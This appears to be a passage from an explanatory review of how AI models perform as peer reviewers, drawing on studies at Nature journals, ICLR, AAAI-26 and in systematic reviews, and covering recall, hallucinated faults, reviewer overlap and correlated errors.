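Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare criticisms in pairs to find out whether reviewers raised the same points. They first checked its answers against 164 pairs that people had labelled. Two criticisms matched if they contained the same objection to the same part of the paper.

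One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as a second human reviewer did (about 26%). Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46% of the human points and 59% of the best ones, those that were fully positive.

The limit of five criticisms explains some of these misses. In a later benchmark based on the same papers, GPT-5.4 matched 27% of the good human points when it could make five criticisms and 42% when it could make 15. Its precision stayed at about 95%, though a model did the grading.

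The human reviewers missed things too, as 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no person had raised. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% were fully positive, compared with 84% and 55% of the points that a person had also raised.

The AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms much more than people did. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. These percentages exaggerate the difference because human reviews are longer. Two shared points make up 2.5% of the 81 possible pairs between two nine-point human reviews, but 12.5% of the 16 possible pairs between two four-point AI reviews. After a rough adjustment for length, each AI point had about 0.9 matches in another AI review, and each human point had about 0.3 in another human review. The AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much, even though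 the three models came from different companies.

A journal would therefore lose little variety by replacing one of its three human reviewers with an AI, but a lot by replacing all three. For 83% of the points the human reviewers made, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but they often made a different objection.

### Faults in the code and faults that were not there

The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and methods, and second most often for reading the authors' code. One paper used neural networks to describe the electrons in a solid. Its main formula multiplied two determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but its written algorithm seemed to multiply two identical ones. GPT-5.2 opened the code and found that it could run in more than one way, so readers could not tell which version the authors meant. No other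 reviewer, human or AI, had noticed the problem. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

Another paper presented a method for simulating how molecules move. An AI reviewer found that the code passed a matrix to a standard routine without checking for a condition that makes the routine fail. The method keeps adding similar molecular shapes, which pushes the matrix towards that condition, and the AI reported that the routine failed when the AI tested it on such a matrix. The program can therefore crash, but this doesn't show that the published results are wrong. A human reviewer asked how the method compared with an established alternative and whether it could work with more accurate calculations.

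The AI reviewers also reported faults that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described the correction in detail. The scientists made 37 comments about errors of this kind. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the length of the material, because an agent that has read more than it can hold summarises the text and loses details.

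The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that the details were missing, but that experiments at CERN keep them internally and nobody expects them to be published. An outsider might still think the practice should change, but one paper's authors can't change it.

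### Feedback for human reviewers at ICLR 2025

AI can also comment on the reviews that people write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The trial assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews considered for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could privately suggest improvements. It checked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

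One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system replied that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Reviewers later revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, usually because the system found nothing to improve. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22%, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

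Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for those in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

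The trial shows that AI can get reviewers to write more specific reviews. It did not measure whether they found more errors in the papers. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. These requirements reduced false alarms but probably also left many misunderstandings uncorrected.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

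AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review a clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing credits. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but they also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. A longer review that makes more claims can both identify more errors and contain more. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so it measures their opinions of the reviews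 rather than the reviews' accuracy.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also measured recall by planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, while the same model found 43% when given a single request for a review.

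| Kind of planted error | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The full system examined each of these subjects in a separate step before writing its review. The significance step found 53% of the errors of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system lost some problems it had already found. One model planted the errors and another judged whether the reviews had caught them. The test did not count false alarms.

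### Choosing between research proposals

A proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because it has no results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

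The researchers' judgements agreed 53% of the time before the discussion, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after the discussion. To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs in which the two scores differed by at least two points. For these pairs, they estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time.

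With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and chance could explain almost all the scores. Fable 5's score may also overstate its ability because it was the highest of many. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

The gap between people and models is therefore real on these pairs, but its size is uncertain. The pairs are also unusual, because the selection favoured cases on which people would agree. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that could search the literature, or a researcher with a week to spend on each proposal, might choose differently.

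Models can also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested them on proposals drawn from ICLR submissions. Experts had judged 327 of these from the proposal alone. On average, the models approved 65% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound. Prompting them to be more critical cut this to about 15%. But their overall score rose only from 49 to 57 out of 100, which implies they also rejected many sound proposals. The stricter prompt mostly changed how readily the models objected, as with the code reviewers that Jin and Chen tested.

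### Whether AI should check faults and people judge importance

An obvious way to divide the work is for AI to look for faults and people to judge novelty and importance. The AAAI results support this. The AI system found far more of the planted errors in correctness than in significance, and the most common complaint in written comments was that it judged novelty and importance poorly.

The 45 scientists rated the AI reviewers' criticisms as more significant but less often correct than the best human reviewer's. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but the scientists were rating how much each criticism mattered to the paper. A reviewer can recognise that a missing control experiment is a serious flaw without knowing whether the finding would matter to the field.

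Models may also learn to predict importance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citation records to judge which papers would have more impact. The model could still do this for later papers, for fields it had not seen in training, and when the papers being compared had similar authors, dates and topics. But citations also reflect fashion, so a model trained on them may favour the same popular ideas as human reviewers and add little as an independent check.

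It may be better to divide reviewing between AI and people according to where the evidence is. The AI reviewers did well when the evidence was in the files, such as a bug in the code or a mismatch between two sections. They did worse when it depended on a field's unwritten customs or on how an experiment would turn out. Even when the evidence is in the files, someone has to check what the AI reports, because it sometimes misses a passage that answers its own objection. People are better at judging importance, but the low agreement between experts shows that their judgement is unreliable too.

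### Separate appraisal followed by adjudication

Systematic reviews combine the results of many studies. Because one person's judgement of a study can be unreliable, two people separately answer the same questions about it, such as whether its methods could have biased the result. They then settle their differences, sometimes with a third person's help. AI can replace one of the two, provided that the other person finishes before seeing its answers.

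*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* suggests how an AI reviewer could work alongside a human one. GPT-5-mini assessed 128 studies of the health effects of a group of industrial chemicals, using passages that people had picked out. Its ratings exactly matched the agreed human ratings 64.5% of the time, while individual people's ratings matched them 87.5% to 91.4% of the time. If one person and the AI rated the same studies, they would therefore disagree on at least 23% to 27% of the ratings, and someone would have to settle those. An error would go unnoticed only if both gave the same wrong rating, which could happen at most 8.6% to 12.5% of the time, because that is how often the person was wrong.

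Pairing one human reviewer with an AI saves a second reviewer's time on the ratings where the person and the AI agree. The conference poster *Strong on the Objective, Divergent on the Subjective* reports a comparison in which two people and an AI-assisted platform separately appraised 25 lung cancer trials. The appraisal took 80 minutes with AI, including human verification, and 310 minutes without it. Overall agreement was almost perfect, but the poster recommends human oversight for subtle judgements about methods. Flemyng (2025), in guidance in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, asks authors to justify their use of AI and to declare it when the AI makes or suggests judgements.

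The procedure is harder to use in ordinary peer review, where reviewers choose what to write about. Two people reviewing the same paper make mostly different points, so one reviewer's silence does not mean disagreement with the other. An editor would have to check nearly every point. A journal could avoid this by also having the person and the AI answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the data support the main claim.

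### Many papers and few AI reviewers

AAAI-26 had more than 28,000 human committee members but only one AI review system. A statistical mistake that one person always overlooks can get through only in the few papers that person reads, while one that the AI system overlooks can get through in any of the 22,977 papers. Adding other companies' models may help less than it seems, because the three AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers often made the same points and Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

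Authors can make the overlap worse by checking their drafts with the same models before they submit. Kim and colleagues offer a free tool for checking drafts. It should improve the papers, but a conference that then reviews them with the same model will find fewer errors. Some respondents to the AAAI survey also worried that authors would write to please the AI reviewer.

Much of this dependence is hidden because reviewers also use AI to write their own reviews. Biswas and colleagues cite a *Nature* report that more than half of researchers now use AI in peer review, often against the rules. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) found that AI-assisted reviews were widespread at ICLR 2024 and raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. An editor may mistake three favourable reviews for independent opinions when all three reviewers consulted the same model.

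An official system at least makes the dependence on AI visible. The AAAI organisers kept records of every stage of the AI reviews, so if someone discovers a kind of error the system misses, the organisers can correct the system and run it again on all the papers.
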